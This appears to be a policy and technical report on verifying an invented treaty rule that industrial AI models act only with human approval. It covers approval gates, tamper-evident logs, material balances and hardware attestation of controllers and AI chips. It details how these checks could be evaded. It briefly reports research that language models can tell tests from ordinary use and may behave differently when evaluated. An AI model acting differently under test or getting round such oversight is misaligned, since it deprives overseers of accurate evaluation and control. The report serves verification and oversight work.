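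Inspectors could install a recorder at a smelter for a month to log each change to a furnace setting. The recorder would be physically unable to send anything to the controller. Inspectors would then compare the log with the plant's approvals. If the log showed 412 changes and the plant could show 409 approvals, managers would have to explain the other three. To protect the plant's secrets, the recorder could store the times of the changes but not the temperatures.

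Managers would know the recorder was there and could comply with the limits for a month, so inspectors would need to leave recorders at some sites permanently or move them without warning. The recorder would also miss any controller it was not connected to, so inspectors would have to trace the plant's cables first.

A learned model may behave differently in a test than in normal use without anyone having intended it, for instance if the tester uses only clean, familiar readings. A large language model may also detect the test and might then act differently, even if its developer was honest. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though less well than people. Testers could make detection harder by replaying the plant's own past data, including its faults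 and gaps.

### Software that changes between visits

A chemical reactor changes little from year to year, but a vendor may update a furnace's AI model every two weeks, so an annual test would cover only one of 26 versions. Inspectors could check for changes by comparing fingerprints of the model's files. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if any part of the file does. A different fingerprint would show that the model had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

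The strictest solution is to test every version before the plant installs it. This would delay security fixes and require 5,200 tests a year for 200 sites with 26 updates each. Sites could share a test only if they ran exactly the same version in a similar way, which is unlikely where vendors adapt models to each furnace.

A cheaper solution is for each site to keep a sealed copy of every version and for inspectors to choose a few to test. Suppose three of the 26 versions could bypass the approval step. Inspectors who tested five versions would have a 49% chance of including at least one of the three, and those who tested 12 would have an 86% chance. Plant managers would not know in advance which versions the inspectors would choose. But dishonest managers could archive one version and run another, so inspectors would also need proof of which software the machine had loaded, perhaps from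 its hardware.

The approval rule allows an easier approach because it limits the model's actions rather than its contents. The plant could put a small conventional program, or gate, between the model and the controllers to hold each proposed setting until a named person approved it. The vendor could then update the model as often as it liked. The gate might stay the same for years, and any change to it would trigger a new test.

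Inspectors would first check that the model could not reach a controller through any other cable or wireless link. They would then submit proposals to the gate with no approval, with an expired approval, or with approval from someone who had left the company, to see whether any setting changed. Since an administrator might still bypass the gate between visits, the recorder and an audit of approvals would have to cover that time. Such a gate would not help verify a limit on learned models in safety functions, so inspectors would need to examine those models themselves.

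### Proposals for inspecting AI

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. Three of these methods are inspections.

At a data centre, inspectors would compare the chips' identification numbers with a declared inventory, look for tampering and read logs of what the chips had computed. At a chip factory, they could estimate the maximum output from the floor area or the number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They could also take chips partway through production and check that they had any features the agreement required. At an AI developer, they would review code, check that the company had carried out its safety tests properly and interview key staff about their concerns.

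Wasil and colleagues would add challenge inspections at short notice and keep inspectors at some sites all the time. They acknowledge that each method has gaps. A data centre could hide hardware or falsify its logs, and a developer could move the work to an organisation that inspectors don't know about. They expect several methods to cover each other's gaps. That is reasonable if the gaps differ, but one dishonest administrator might be able to falsify both the chip logs and the training records.

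Their paper covers how companies develop AI and leaves unauthorised deployment to future research. The approval rule concerns deployment, so only some of the paper's proposals apply to factories. Inspectors could list controllers by serial number, as they would list chips. Interviews might be even more useful in a smelter than in an AI company where only a handful of engineers understood a training run, because dozens of operators would know whether the furnace changed its own settings.

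Continuous monitoring would be hard to extend to 200 plants. Posting one inspector at each plant for a single shift a day would take 73,000 inspector-days a year, about 33 times the 2,223 that the OPCW used for its 200 industry inspections in 2024. The parties could still continuously monitor a few plants that make robots or controllers, where a breach would most help a country expand its automated production.

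*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with outside sources such as news reports and trade data. Krawec considers a public database of outside sources the easiest tool to copy for AI, because researchers could build one without government permission. Krawec rates a full inventory of data-centre hardware poorly for now, because no international body has the power to demand one.

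Two states with a treaty could give an inspectorate that power, so an inventory would be more practical for the 200 sites than for the world's data centres. The database could help from the first day because suppliers like to announce their automation projects, as several makers of driverless mining trucks have done. If a vendor's press release describes a model that adjusts furnace settings at a smelter whose declaration lists no AI, inspectors have good reason to visit that smelter next.

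## Logs and material balances

Inspectors can see how a smelter runs on the day they visit, but to find out who changed the furnace temperature last March, they need records from that month and some reason to trust them. They can use a log of what a model proposed and who approved it to check whether the site followed the approval rule. A material balance compares what entered a site with what left it and what remains. A discrepancy can suggest that metal went somewhere the site did not declare.

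### What the log has to contain

This table shows a log entry for one change to a furnace in the invented agreement.

| Item | Example | What an inspector can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fingerprint of the files for version 4.2 | Whether the site declared this version |
| Input | 5,000 sensor readings from 03:09 | What the model had to go on |
| Proposed action | Raise furnace 2's target from 1,250 to 1,265 °C | Whether the proposal matches the command |
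| Approver | Ana Reyes, shift manager | Whether she had the authority and was at work |
| Times | Proposal 03:10:05, approval 03:11:20, command 03:11:22 | Whether the approval came before the command |
| Command sent to the equipment | Set furnace 2's target to 1,265 °C | Whether the furnace received what she approved |

A plant could break the rule at several of these steps. If the log stopped at the approval, a program could show Reyes 1,265 °C and send the controller 1,280 °C. The log should also include her refusals, because a furnace that reaches 1,265 °C a few minutes after she refused that temperature is strong evidence of a breach. The site could still record version 4.2 while running version 4.3, unless the computer's hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded.

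CISA and its partners recommend much of this in their voluntary guidance of December 2025. They advise plant owners to list their AI components and whatever relies on them, and to log the inputs and outputs of both. They also advise giving the AI its own identity in the log, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, a model that used Reyes's account would leave the same record as Reyes.

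The agencies warn that an AI system's decisions can be difficult to trace or explain, which can complicate regulatory audits. Engineers usually build some randomness into large language models, so inspectors who gave the same version the same input might get a different answer. The log therefore has to include the original output.

The approval rule avoids much of this problem. Inspectors need to know that the model proposed 1,265 °C and that Reyes agreed, but not why the model chose that temperature. The reasons would matter more after an accident, or if inspectors wanted to judge whether she had enough information to decide.

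Tracing is also harder when the planner is an AI model at head office. If the model orders 900 tonnes of copper and a conventional scheduling program turns the order into 30 furnace settings, each of the 30 log entries should include the order's number. Otherwise, an inspector would find 30 commands and no sign that a model was involved.

### A chain of fingerprints

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a breach. A tamper-evident log lets others detect edits, although it can't prevent them. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on the whole log up to that point.

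A toy version of this calculation multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new target temperature and the approver's badge number, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so the calculation starts from 0.

| Entry | Target (°C) | Approver's badge | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 214 | 7 × 0 + 1,250 + 214 = 1,464 | 464 |
| 2 | 1,290 | None (0) | 7 × 464 + 1,290 + 0 = 4,538 | 538 |
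| 3 | 1,255 | 131 | 7 × 538 + 1,255 + 131 = 5,152 | 152 |

Entry 2 is a breach, since nobody approved the change. If a manager later adds badge 214 to it, its fingerprint changes from 538 to 752. The software calculated entry 3's fingerprint from 538, so an inspector who repeats the calculations will notice that the two entries no longer fit.

But the manager can repeat the calculations too. If he recalculates entry 3 from 752, its fingerprint becomes 650 and the whole chain is consistent again, so an inspector who sees only the plant's copy will find nothing wrong. If an outside party received the original fingerprint, 152, before the change, the inspector can compare it with 650 and conclude that somebody altered the log. The outside copy also reveals deletions, since a log that now ends at entry 1 won't contain 152.

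The manager could easily cheat the toy formula by adjusting other numbers until the last fingerprint was 152 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character fingerprint that depends on every character in the entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

The outside party could be the other state, a third-party auditor or a union. It needs a new fingerprint of the log often, because the latest one protects only the entries made before it. If a site sends one every hour, the staff have up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries.

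An hour between fingerprints is too long for checking the approval rule, which requires approval before the action. A model could change the furnace at 03:10, and a manager could add an approval at 03:30 and date it 03:09. The fingerprint sent at 04:00 would then confirm a false record. To prevent this, the gate between the model and the controllers could send out the fingerprint of each approval and hold the command until a receipt arrived. Delaying a change to a furnace's target temperature by a few seconds would rarely matter.

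But issuing receipts from abroad would require a lasting connection into the plant, which CISA and its partners advise owners to avoid. Inspectors could instead leave a sealed device at the site to issue the receipts and send out copies of the fingerprints.

Fingerprints also help protect secrets, since nobody can turn one back into a temperature. But if an entry is short, someone could guess its contents by trying every possibility until a fingerprint matches. An entry that contained only one of 500 temperatures, one of 20 names and one of the 3,600 seconds in an hour would have 36 million possible versions, and an ordinary laptop could try them all within minutes. Adding a long random number to each entry makes guessing hopeless, and the plant can show that number to inspectors when they check the entry.

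### What an unaltered log can miss

A chain of fingerprints protects only the entries it contains. If an engineer connects the model to the controller by a second cable, changes sent that way never reach the log, and every fingerprint still matches. Inspectors therefore have to compare the log with other records, such as the controller's own list of changes or data from a recorder they might install themselves.

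CISA and its partners recommend collecting network flow logs for AI systems. These logs show which computers exchanged data, when, and how much. If the flow log has more connections from the gate to the controller than the approval log has commands, the plant should explain the difference. The extra connections may be harmless, such as routine checks that the controller is still working, but the flow log alone usually can't confirm this because it doesn't usually include the content of messages. One administrator may be able to edit all these records, so the site should add them to the chain as well.

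A complete log can also contain false information. If a thermometer reads 40 °C too low, the log will record the wrong temperature, and Reyes may approve an increase that she would otherwise have refused. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, replayed normal readings to the monitoring systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while it damaged the plant's centrifuges. The managers of a cheating smelter could do something similar more easily, since they own the sensors.

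The best remedy is a sensor that the plant doesn't control. CISA and its partners suggest, for safety reasons, that staff learn to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature, voltage and their own senses. Inspectors could do the same with a sealed thermometer. If the plant's thermometer and the inspectors' each have a typical error of 5 °C, their readings would typically differ by about 7 °C, so a gap of 40 °C would be hard to explain by chance. But furnace conditions can damage instruments, so inspectors would have to rule out a broken thermometer before accusing anyone. At an electric furnace, the grid company's electricity records might also help, since extra heat needs extra power.

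Approvals given without thought are harder to detect, because the log still contains every required entry. The most useful measure is the time between a proposal appearing on the screen and its approval. If an operator had 12 minutes for each proposal and approved half of them within three seconds, she probably didn't read the sensor data. The software could also record whether she opened that data before deciding.

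A fast approval is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the operator was inattentive. An experienced operator who has watched the furnace all night may need only three seconds to recognise a sensible change, while a bored one can leave a proposal on the screen for ten minutes and then approve it unread. Once operators learn that inspectors question any approval made in under ten seconds, many will wait eleven seconds. Inspectors could look for a cluster of approvals just above the threshold, much as a cluster of readings just below the legal limit exposed the auditors in Gujarat. A better test of attention would be to insert deliberately bad proposals that a careful operator should refuse.

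### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, one of three articles on logs, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an explanation by the German electrical engineering association VDE, these logs should help detect new risks, let the maker follow the system's performance after sale, and let the firm using the system monitor it.

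Article 19 requires the system's maker to keep the automatic logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the firm that uses the system. Each must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes the first text as *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission publishes the second as *Article 26*.

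None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Many furnace models will never have to comply, because they don't count as safety components. Machines come under the Machinery Regulation instead, and the rules for them may leave a gap, because the list of AI Act articles that the Commission must reflect in that regulation includes Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26.

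The maker of an AI-controlled press would then have to keep any logs it controls, but the factory that runs the press might have no matching duty. If the press stores its logs at the factory, the maker may not control them, and it's possible that neither company would have to keep them. The Machinery Regulation's other requirements or national law could close some of this gap.

The AI Act's closest equivalent to an approval log is its logging requirement for remote biometric identification. According to VDE, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Negotiators could use almost the same wording to require a record of who verified furnace settings.

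Six months is too short a time to keep logs at the 200 sites. If inspectors make 52 random visits a year, the average site waits almost four years between visits, and most of its log would be deleted before they arrived. Storage is cheap enough to keep records for much longer. At 1,200 proposals a day and 50 kilobytes per entry, five years of records would take about 110 gigabytes, which fits on many phones. Logs that included video would need far more space.

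### Draft standards for AI logs

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft from two international standards bodies, sets out how AI systems should log events. An entry can include the time, the source, the type of event, the data and the event's severity. A person overriding the system counts as an event. Entries should follow the order of events where technically feasible, and the maker has to justify the accuracy of the timestamps.

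Under the draft, organisations choose which events to log according to risk. That makes sense for a company managing its own product but not for a treaty, because a smelter could decide that small temperature changes carry little risk and leave them out. A treaty would have to list the events. The draft also requires organisations to work out what protection their logs need against tampering, so two plants could both comply while one used a chain of cryptographic hashes and the other a password.

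The maker must also specify how its system handles failures, such as the log's memory filling up. Under the approval rule, the gate should then stop sending the model's commands. If it kept sending them unrecorded, a plant could avoid leaving evidence by filling the memory on purpose.

According to VDE's summary, the draft lets third parties see logs if they have permission, can keep the data secure and will delete it when they no longer need it. Foreign inspectors might struggle to meet the last condition, since they would want to keep evidence in case of a dispute. They could delete the log but keep its latest fingerprint. In a dispute, the plant would then have to produce a log that matched the fingerprint.

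Neither this standard nor its European companion, EN 18229-1, was final in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage and that EN 18229-1 was still open for comments. The British edition of the EN 18229-1 draft, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 28 May. A catalogue entry for the European edition of the international standard lists its publication date as June 2027. Once the EU formally cites such a standard, regulators presume that a product following it meets the matching legal requirements, so makers will have a strong reason to follow it when they build their logs.

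### A balance in tonnes

Nuclear inspectors don't rely only on a plant's account of its decisions. They also count the material:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nothing had gone missing, the result would be zero. The same sum works for copper if the plant counts the copper in each load. The total weight of ore and other materials would be misleading, because much of it leaves the furnace as waste rock and gas.

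Suppose a smelter starts the year with 1,000 tonnes of copper on site, receives 20,000 tonnes, ships 19,400 tonnes and ends the year with 1,450 tonnes:

1,000 + 20,000 − 19,400 − 1,450 = 150 tonnes unaccounted for

Whether 150 tonnes is suspicious depends on how accurately the smelter measures. Suppose the typical error is 40 tonnes in the receipts, 40 in the shipments and 20 in the two stock counts together. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical combined error is the square root of 40² + 40² + 20², or 60 tonnes. The missing 150 tonnes is 2.5 times that.

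If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest smelter would show a gap this large about once in 160 years. But inspectors would be checking many smelters. If 50 of the 200 sites were honest smelters, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of them had such a gap in any given year. The error of 60 tonnes also leaves out some innocent explanations. Copper can soak into a furnace's lining, and a scale that always reads 0.5% too high would add 100 tonnes to the receipts. Inspectors should test the scales and recount the stock before they accuse anyone.

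If the gap survives those checks, the smelter may have sent copper to an undeclared plant. If each robot contains 10 kg of copper, an invented but modest figure, 150 tonnes would be enough for 15,000 robots. A material balance could therefore help enforce a limit on how many machines a country builds, or on how much a network of plants makes for itself. It would also avoid some of the arguments over prices, because the weight of the copper doesn't depend on what one plant charges another.

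A cheat who diverted only 60 tonnes of copper a year could hide the loss within the error of a single year's balance. After nine years, though, 540 tonnes would be missing, while the random error would have grown to only about 170 tonnes. Large plants are the hardest to check because their errors are larger in tonnes. This problem is worse in the nuclear industry. A plant that processed 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an error of 1% could not confidently account for 80 kg, which is ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

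The balance also fails if the smelter leaves the same material out of both its receipts and its shipments. If it receives 500 tonnes from an undeclared mine, ships 500 tonnes to an undeclared factory and records neither, the result doesn't change. Inspectors would have to compare the smelter's records with those of its suppliers and customers, and with its electricity use. If a declared mine reports sending 20,300 tonnes to the smelter and the smelter reports receiving 20,000, at least one of the figures is wrong.

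A material balance cannot show whether people or a model made the decisions. The smelter could have let a model buy the ore, set every temperature and choose the customers, and the balance would still be 150 tonnes. Inspectors also cannot draw up a balance for the models themselves, because a smelter could send copies of its model to 100 undeclared plants and still have the original.

Inspectors can check settings with a similar sum. Suppose a furnace's target was 1,250 °C on Monday morning, and the week's log shows approved changes of up 15, down 10 and up 5. The controller should now show 1,260 °C. If it shows 1,275, somebody or something has added 15 degrees without a logged approval. Settings are stored numbers with no measurement error, so even a one-degree difference needs an explanation. But if a model raised the target at midnight and lowered it back at four, the sum would still match,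 and inspectors would have to find the change in the controller's own history or the readings of an independent thermometer.

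## Hardware checks on controllers and AI chips

A smelter's computer can run a different version of a model from the one recorded in its log. Attestation could reveal this, because the device's hardware signs a statement of which software the device has loaded. Most proposals for using attestation to check AI agreements concern chips in data centres, but researchers have also begun to test it on industrial controllers.

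### How a device shows what it has loaded

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general method for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Suppose inspectors want to check the gate at a smelter, the program that holds a model's proposed furnace settings until a named person approves them. The gate runs on its own small computer, which contains a security chip. The check has five steps:

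1. When the computer starts, a program in permanent memory calculates a fingerprint of the next program and stores it where later programs can't change it.
2. Each program does the same for the one after it, until the computer holds fingerprints of its startup software, its operating system, the gate program and the gate's settings file.
3. The inspectors' computer sends a random number that it has never used before.
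4. The security chip signs the fingerprints and the random number together, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
5. The inspectors' computer checks the signature and the number, then compares each fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

The order of the first two steps matters because a tampered program that took its own fingerprint could report the original version's fingerprint. No earlier program checks the first one, so inspectors have to trust the computer's manufacturer. The other state may be reluctant to do so if the manufacturer is in the inspected country.

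The random number stops the smelter from recording a good answer on Monday and replaying it on Tuesday while running different software, because Tuesday's answer must contain Tuesday's number. But the number does not force the computer to examine its software again. *Freshness Nonces for Remote Attestation* (Tschofenig, 2026) explains that the fingerprint of a startup program normally changes only when someone updates that program. If the gate last started in March, its answer in June may still contain March's fingerprints and miss a change someone made to the running program in April. Inspectors could reduce this risk by asking for a restart or requiring the gate to recalculate its fingerprints regularly.

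A later draft of the same document, IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), leaves open whether the checker or the party relying on the check creates the random number. Either would work in a treaty, as long as the smelter doesn't create the number. A smelter that knew it in advance could prepare an honest answer before changing the software.

Birkholz and colleagues also describe a use similar to the approval rule. Equipment that could cause harm, such as machinery for hazardous chemical processing, would accept commands only from a device that had passed attestation. A furnace controller could therefore reject the gate's commands if somebody had replaced the gate's software. This would prevent the tampering from affecting the furnace, whereas a report to inspectors would only reveal it afterwards.

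### What attestation leaves out

A matching fingerprint shows that the gate loaded approved software, but not that the software works well. If version 4.2 of a furnace model has a flaw that makes it recommend 1,400 °C when a sensor fails, a computer running version 4.2 will still pass attestation. Inspectors still have to test the model, and attestation only confirms that the plant is using the version they tested.

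The settings file needs a fingerprint too, because an administrator may be able to turn off the approval step by changing one word in it, without touching the program. But the file also changes for ordinary reasons, such as when a new shift manager joins the list of approvers. Unless the plant keeps such details in a separate file, inspectors would have to update their list of approved fingerprints after each of these changes.

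Attestation also covers only the devices that respond to it. If an engineer plugs a laptop into the furnace controller, the gate will still pass attestation while the laptop changes the temperature. Inspectors would have to find the cable another way.

A more ambitious version, called control-flow attestation, records the path a program takes through its instructions as it runs. This could reveal an attacker who made approved software skip the approval step. *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, 2025) argues that earlier versions produced too much data for the small processors in many devices, and presents a method whose records grow more slowly. Control-flow attestation could suit a gate, which has a few clear steps in a fixed order. It would reveal much less about a learned model, because a typical neural network runs nearly the same instructions whether it recommends 1,250 °C or 1,400 °C.

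Inspectors also have to decide how often to run these checks. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tested repeated checks on AI agents running on large shared computers. Detecting a change took about half the interval between checks, or 0.5 seconds with a check every second and 5 seconds with one every ten. Checking every second used only about 0.04% of the verifying computer's processor time.

Those delays apply only if the plant doesn't time its software changes around the checks. A cheating plant could load other software just after one check and restore the approved version before the next. Checking at random times would make this harder. A plant that runs unapproved software for an hour has a 37% chance of avoiding every check if they come once an hour on average, and about a 0.25% chance if they come every ten minutes on average.

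### Proposals for data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, contains the most detailed plan for checking AI chips. It covers work that uses thousands of high-end AI chips for months. The paper proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others. Three are technical, and the other three are whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence.

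Some checks use security features built into the chips. With secure boot, a chip won't start system software without an approved signature, whereas attestation only reports what the chip started. The approved software could then sign certificates showing that a particular model produced a particular output. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that each keeps secret from the other. For example, a vendor could supply its furnace model and inspectors their tests, and the chip would release only a pass or a fail.

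The other two technical layers use separate devices. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips for inspectors to compare with the work the data centre had declared. Sensors would measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on computers they trusted, then check whether all the declared work added up to the amount of computing estimated from the sensor readings.

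*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses four mechanisms from an August 2024 workshop. Chips could sign measurements of their own work, limit how many other chips they connect to, or require a licence that expires after a set amount of computing, which would let another party disable them. The fourth mechanism checks a chip's location by timing its responses to servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server.

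*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers placing a secure processor beside each AI chip to check its work, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The paper also suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, but the slow link would prevent it from efficiently joining other groups to train a large model.

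### How ready the proposals are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness, from deployable today to speculative. The table compares its assessment with those in the other three papers.

| Source | Possible soon | Needs more time |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes and interviews, with little preparation | Chip features, network taps and sensors, which a party could probably get around until research makes substantial progress |
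| O'Gara and colleagues | Some mechanisms may need only software updates to existing chips | Major chip redesigns, which could take several years to reach production |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections | Most other methods, which need years of research; one version of the secure processor could be ready to fit in under two years |
| Ansari | Physical inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' records | Meters inside chips, which need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to spread widely |

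Ansari takes the last estimate from an earlier study by Aarne and colleagues. If development had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, meters would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari is more optimistic about ordinary commercial attestation, which needs engineering but no basic research. A version that could withstand attacks by a government that has the chip in its own laboratory is further away.

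All the papers except O'Gara and colleagues' conclude that inspections or interviews can start before the hardware is ready. These three papers draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate trials would be. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often replace technology. If a country lets inspectors walk through its data centres or smelters and install cameras, there is less need for perfect hardware checks.

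Mistakes in hardware can also be expensive, because makers often can't fix a flaw in a chip after selling it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They think separate devices would avoid the worst of this problem, since an agreement's members could design the devices for security and add them to existing chips. But such devices would measure the chips' work less precisely than features inside the chips.

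### When a model in the cloud directs the factory

Some of this would carry over directly to a smelter where a model running in a data centre chooses the next day's ore and furnace temperatures each night. The data centre's chips could sign a certificate identifying the model and the plan it produced. The smelter's gate would check the certificate, show the plan to a manager and store her approval with the plan. Inspectors could then match each plan to a declared model without finding out which computer had run the model.

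*EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.18 seconds for the combined attestation of an ordinary processor, an AI chip and the application using them. That delay would hardly matter for a nightly plan, but a haul truck at 40 km/h travels 13 metres in that time. A model that steered trucks from a data centre would therefore have to pass attestation before it started work rather than before each decision.

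The size of the computation is also less of a problem here than for the training runs that most AI proposals try to limit. Ansari reports that Confidential Computing on AI chips does not yet cover work spread over several chips, while training a leading model uses hundreds or thousands. A model that plans for one smelter might fit on a single chip.

But small models are also easy to hide. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and sensors can estimate their total work to within 5%, about 500 chips could be doing something undeclared, and an unapproved planner might need only eight. It would therefore be better for the gate to reject any plan without a valid certificate than for inspectors to search the data centre for a forbidden model. Inspectors might also have no right to enter the data centre if it is in a country that never signed the agreement.

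The smelter could download the model and run it locally instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the files of important models inside a data centre and monitoring it closely. This might work for a vendor's large model, but it can't work for a furnace model that the smelter's own engineers trained on an ordinary computer.

### Controllers that run for decades

High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, according to O'Gara and colleagues. A rule about data centres can therefore exclude nearly all chips, while a rule about factories would have to cover many cheap chips from many makers, in equipment that owners keep for decades.

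*AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) measured how long attestation takes on controllers. The tests used Raspberry Pi 5s, which are small, cheap computers, running OpenPLC, open-source software that makes an ordinary computer work as a programmable logic controller. Attestation time depended heavily on whether the computer had to reread all 6,239 files in the OpenPLC installation.

| Task | Time |
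|---|---|
| One control cycle, in which the controller reads its inputs and sets its outputs | 10 ms allowed |
| Slowest cycle while the computer also produced short reports or signatures | 0.317 ms |
| Fingerprint of all the software, with the files already in fast memory | 392 ms |
| Fingerprint of all the software, read from storage | 8.35 seconds |

The controller never missed its deadline in 210,000 cycles while it produced short reports or signed batches of them in the background. But those reports reused a small stored summary of the software, and a full check would take between 39 and 835 control cycles. A computer with a spare processor core could perhaps run the full check in the background, while on an older controller it might have to wait for a maintenance stop. A plant could send short reports every second and do a full check once a week, but inspectors would then have less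 evidence about changes made between full checks.

Much smaller devices can be fast if the check is simple enough. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) reports about 13 milliseconds to check a request and 30 to produce an answer on a device running at 8 MHz, roughly 300 times slower than the fastest setting on Das's computers. The two steps together would take about 43 milliseconds, more than four 10-millisecond control cycles, so the device would have to spread the work out or answer when the machine was idle.

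A controller that a plant buys now may still be running when quantum computers can forge the signatures that most devices use today. Newer signatures should resist this attack but take longer to produce. In earlier tests on OpenPLC, they accounted for between 88% and 99% of the time each attestation took.

Das and colleagues therefore sign reports in batches. Each controller adds a short code to its report, using a secret key that it shares with a central computer. The central computer checks the codes, combines the reports and signs the whole batch once. With 4,096 reports in a batch and a permanent record of each batch, the central computer's average work per report fell from 4.35 milliseconds to about 0.005. Batching slightly delays the discovery of a missing report. If 600 devices each reported once a minute, a batch would fill in about seven minutes.

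The shared key would be a problem in a treaty because the central computer, which also holds it, could write a false report and add a valid code. If the smelter owned the central computer, foreign inspectors would again have to trust the smelter. Das and colleagues add a second code to each report, made with a key that only the controller knows. The controller reveals this key after the central computer has signed the batch. Anyone can then check that the controller wrote the report, and it is too late to forge a report with the key.

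However, Das and colleagues ran their tests on a bench rather than in a factory, and commercial controllers may be much slower than a Raspberry Pi 5. They also exclude some of the most important attacks by assuming that nobody physically extracts a key from a device, alters the program that takes the fingerprints, or changes the software in memory after the check. An outside hacker might find these attacks difficult, but the owner of a smelter could attempt all three in private.

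### Checking the gate instead of every controller

Many older controllers have no security chip and can't attest. Replacing them would be slow. If controllers last 20 years and plants replace them at a steady rate, only a fifth would be new after four years, which is how long Ansari's source allows for AI chips to spread.

Checking every controller would also require a very long list of approved fingerprints. If each of the 200 sites had 500 controllers, inspectors would have 100,000 to check. Engineers write or adjust many control programs for a single machine, so the list might need tens of thousands of fingerprints, and an ordinary repair could make any of them out of date.

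The parties could attest only the gates. With three gates per site, there would be 600 devices, all running the same short program, and the old controllers could stay in place. Inspectors would need to approve one program instead of tens of thousands. An old controller can't verify that a command came from an approved gate, so the plant would have to arrange its cables to let only approved gates send commands. Inspectors would then have to check the wiring, which is less convenient than checking a signature but easier for most people to understand.

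### When the owner is the attacker

Researchers with physical access have broken some of the hardware meant to protect such keys and programs, and the inspected party has physical access to its own devices every day. Security engineers usually try to protect an owner from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that here the owner may be the attacker. If a smelter's engineers extract the gate's secret key, they can use another computer to sign any answer they like, and inspectors will see a perfect record.

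Ansari thinks that defeating a device should cost a company more than complying, and that if a government attacks a device, the attack should leave traces that inspectors can find. Ansari compares this with the IAEA's approach to nuclear sites, and thinks it would be a mistake to demand unbreakable hardware. Opening and altering chips one by one is slow even for a government. A hidden flaw that a manufacturer put into every chip would be worse, because one act of cheating would affect them all.

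Giving each gate a different key would force a cheating owner to repeat the attack at every gate. Inspectors could then take a random sample to a laboratory. If somebody had altered 30 of the 600 gates, a sample of about 57 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would still need to recognise the damage, and a skilled attacker might leave very little.

Ansari says that security shown in data centres may not carry over to small devices in the field, and cites continuing flaws in those devices' protected areas. Data centres have guards and cameras, but a gate may sit in a cabinet beside a conveyor that few people visit at night, so its surroundings also need some protection if it is to be trusted.

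### Simpler physical checks

Plants can also use single-purpose equipment with little or no software. This table shows which limits each type could help inspectors test.

| Check | Limit it can test | How a plant might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| One-way network link | No remote access for the vendor; or a model that may only advise | A hidden modem, or files on a memory stick |
| Hard-wired safety interlock | No learned model in a safety function | A wire that bypasses the interlock between visits |
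| Seal on a cabinet or socket | None by itself, but it protects the other checks | A copied seal, or a way in that leaves the seal intact |
| Independent network monitor | Recorded human approval; no remote access for the vendor | Commands sent over a cable that the monitor doesn't watch |

A one-way link is usually a glass fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so changing the software can't reverse the link. If the link carries readings out of the plant, a foreign vendor can't use it to alter the furnace's settings.

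Inside the plant, a one-way link could also limit a model to displaying recommendations. The model would receive temperature readings but could send nothing back to the controllers, so an operator would have to type in any changes. This would work for a furnace that needs a few changes an hour, but not for a fleet of driverless trucks that needs constant instructions.

One-way links make updates and attestation harder. Technicians may have to carry updates in on a memory stick, which could also bring in an unapproved model. If data can only leave the plant, inspectors can't send in the random number that attestation requires. They could instead leave a sealed device inside the plant that generates the numbers, checks the answers and sends the results out through the link.

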